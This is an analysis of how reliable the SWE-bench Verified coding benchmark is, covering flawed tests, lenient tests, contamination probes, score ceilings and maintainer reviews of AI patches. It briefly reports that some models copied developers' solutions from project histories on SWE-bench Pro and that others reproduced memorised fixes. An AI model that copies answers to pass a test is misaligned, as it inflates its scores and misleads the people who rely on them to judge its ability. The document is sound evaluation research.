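OpenAI found far more flaws in its February 2026 audit. It picked 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. A second team then checked every problem a reviewer flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material flaws. In 49, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue did not specify, and in 26 they checked for behaviour the issue did not ask for. The remaining seven had other problems.

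One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is about pylint's diagram generator ignoring type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error before any test runs.

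A sympy task has the other common flaw. The developers had fixed three issues in one pull request, but the benchmark gives the model only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate. Brand and Denain looked at tasks that five systems had all failed, where flaws should be most common, and found flaws in 35% of them. OpenAI chose its tasks less narrowly and still found a higher rate. Part of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly each team checked, since six reviewers could flag each of OpenAI's tasks and one flag was enough to prompt a second check.

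### Tests that accept bad patches

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for incorrect patches that the original tests had accepted. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran these on the reference patches and on patches that had passed the original tests. When two patches for the same task behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed an error.

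One task, from a subset of SWE-bench other than Verified, required a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test removed x and y values from the same rows. A patch from IBM's system dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns ended up with different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only an x value was missing.

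The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Leaderboard systems had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 were wrong. The benchmark's software also parsed some test logs incorrectly. In one case it treated the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such errors exposed 79 bad patches, for a combined total of 169 distinct patches.

That averages fewer than four patches per system, or about 0.8 points, across 45 leaderboard entries. Amazon's system lost 1.4 points and fell from sole first place into a tie, and 11 of the 45 rankings changed. The extra tests probably also missed some bad patches. The benchmark does not run projects' full test suites. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran them and found that some patches had broken code elsewhere.

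Lenient tests added about a point to the average score of the 2024 systems that Yu and colleagues checked. If OpenAI's audit is right, overly strict tests could lower a model's score by up to 16 points.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, which it began to suspect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A human expert might also have known this, but it supplied the detail that the issue left out.

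OpenAI then tested three models more systematically: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the tests, then allowed it up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

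All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the label of the username task, django\_\_django-11099, and a request for its text and solution. It gave the new pattern and the correct line numbers. Its pattern kept the `^` at the front, as the developers' patch did and Grosse's suggestion did not, so it had probably memorised the fix itself.
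- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and named the right file and function, along with the exact condition that the developers had added.
- Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fix deleted those lines. Opus 4.5 had memorised code that was in Astropy before the fix, and a model attempting the task would see that code anyway.

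OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, arguing that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training. Its examples show that this exposure happened, but not how much it raised scores.

OpenAI did not probe Opus 4.1. The closest evidence is from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), which tested its predecessor, Opus 4, in several ways. In one test, models received the code just before each passage the developers had changed, with no description of the bug. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many fixes are only a few lines long, so a better model might also guess more of them.

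Another of their tests deals with this problem by comparing different sets of tasks. The researchers deleted whole functions from a file, asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file, and measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that matched the developers' code. For Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Good guessing would not explain a gap that large unless the newer functions were much harder to predict. Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4, so it had probably memorized much the same code from these projects.

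Anthropic published its own analysis in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the reference. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any of the compared models looked suspicious, and recalculated the scores at many levels of strictness.

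Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%. Anthropic's main setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, and this shrank the lead by at most 3.5 points. But Anthropic found signs of memorisation. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developers' version and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

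This is good evidence against the claim that memorisation explains the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence about whether both scores were too high, because a model that remembers only the name of a parameter, as GPT-5.2 did, can write the rest in its own way and leave little for an auditor to detect.

### The 84% ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that an honest solution cannot pass, the highest honest score is:

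(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Opus 4.1's 74.5% is below that limit. If it failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved 372.5 of the other 418, or 89%. The best models of 2026 scored well above the limit. The table gives the fewest flawed tasks each model must have passed, assuming it solved all 418 others. Mythos Preview's score comes from Anthropic and the rest from Vals AI's SWE-bench page, as of September 2026.

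| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 482 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

These models passed most of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. GPT-5.2's `edit_only` parameter suggests that recall explains some of this. A model might also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from project histories on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page says that its runs block internet access and delete the project history that follows each issue, which contains the developers' fix. Vals AI describes no such deletion.

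A capable model can also guess some of the missing details. The pylint tests import `get_visibility` alongside `get_annotation`, so the name `get_annotation` fits a pattern, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. A model that tests related cases might fix all three sympy bugs after reading about one. Guesswork is unlikely to explain a pass where the tests require an arbitrary name or exact wording.

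Repaired test environments probably explain little. The SWE-bench team has fixed many tasks that would not run properly, but the flaws in OpenAI's 82 tasks were in their tests or descriptions, which repairing the environment doesn't fix.

That leaves the possibility that the audit was too strict. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 failed to solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 now and then. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro raises the same doubt. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation of the benchmark, yet the best model had already passed 80.3% of them. (Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which would make them easier to pass.)

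A mixture of recall and an overly strict audit seems most likely. Working out how much each contributed would require each model's results on the 82 tasks, and OpenAI's article names only a few of those tasks.

The benchmark was saturated. Seven models from five companies scored between 95% and 97% in Vals AI's runs, a spread of ten tasks. Failure was also no longer closely related to difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks rated as taking more than an hour, but only 95% of those rated as taking 15 minutes to an hour. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

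### What maintainers would merge

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often that would happen.

METR had four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's older runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These include the Claude models released just before and just after Opus 4.1, but not Opus 4.1 itself.

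The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told who or what had written them. They could accept a patch or request changes. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, both of which helped the models. For its main results, METR counted every patch that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these patches years before, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

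After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 points below their scores from the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The human baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. It is based on only 47 patches, so its standard error is about seven points, which METR's error estimates leave out. The gap would still be large with a baseline of 61% (about 20 points) or 75% (about 27 points). It also appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

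Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, despite passing the tests. Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because many of the additional patches had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, even though the August 2025 scores were nearly equal.

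METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The study covers only one scaffold and three projects, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depends on which models METR includes.

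The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task. If those tasks had resembled the ones OpenAI audited, about 16 would have had flawed tests. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so even if all 16 tasks had a working patch, one would expect them to accept about six.

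One is still a low number, which supports the view that OpenAI's audit was too strict. Maintainers know their project's conventions and may expect contributors to follow them even when the issue doesn't mention them. But METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and an unfair test can still reject a bad patch. The result gives reason to doubt the figure of 82, though the sample is too small to provide a better estimate.

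### Senior SWE-Bench

Later benchmarks try to measure code quality directly. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects in several programming languages, with short instructions that read like a message from a colleague. One of its two scores, the basic solve rate, counts patches that work. For new features, an AI agent adapts the tests to each submitted solution, so a patch should not fail for lacking a function name that the instructions never gave.

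The "tasteful" solve rate counts only patches that also satisfy a task-specific rubric, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's existing practices and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge quality, and the benchmark averages their scores. Snorkel AI calibrated the thresholds against human reviewers, but the models' scores are still a less direct test than asking a project's own maintainers.

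Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reported a three-way tie in July between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a tasteful solve rate of 34.7% (33 of the 95 tasks that counted). Thirteen tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one.

Opus 5 had the highest basic solve rate, 62.1%, compared with 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks and vaguer instructions probably account for much of that 35-point drop. Applying the quality standards lowered its score by another 27 points. By November, Opus 5.5 led with a tasteful solve rate of 39.3%. Its basic rate was 61.8%, slightly below Opus 5's, so its lead came entirely from better code quality.
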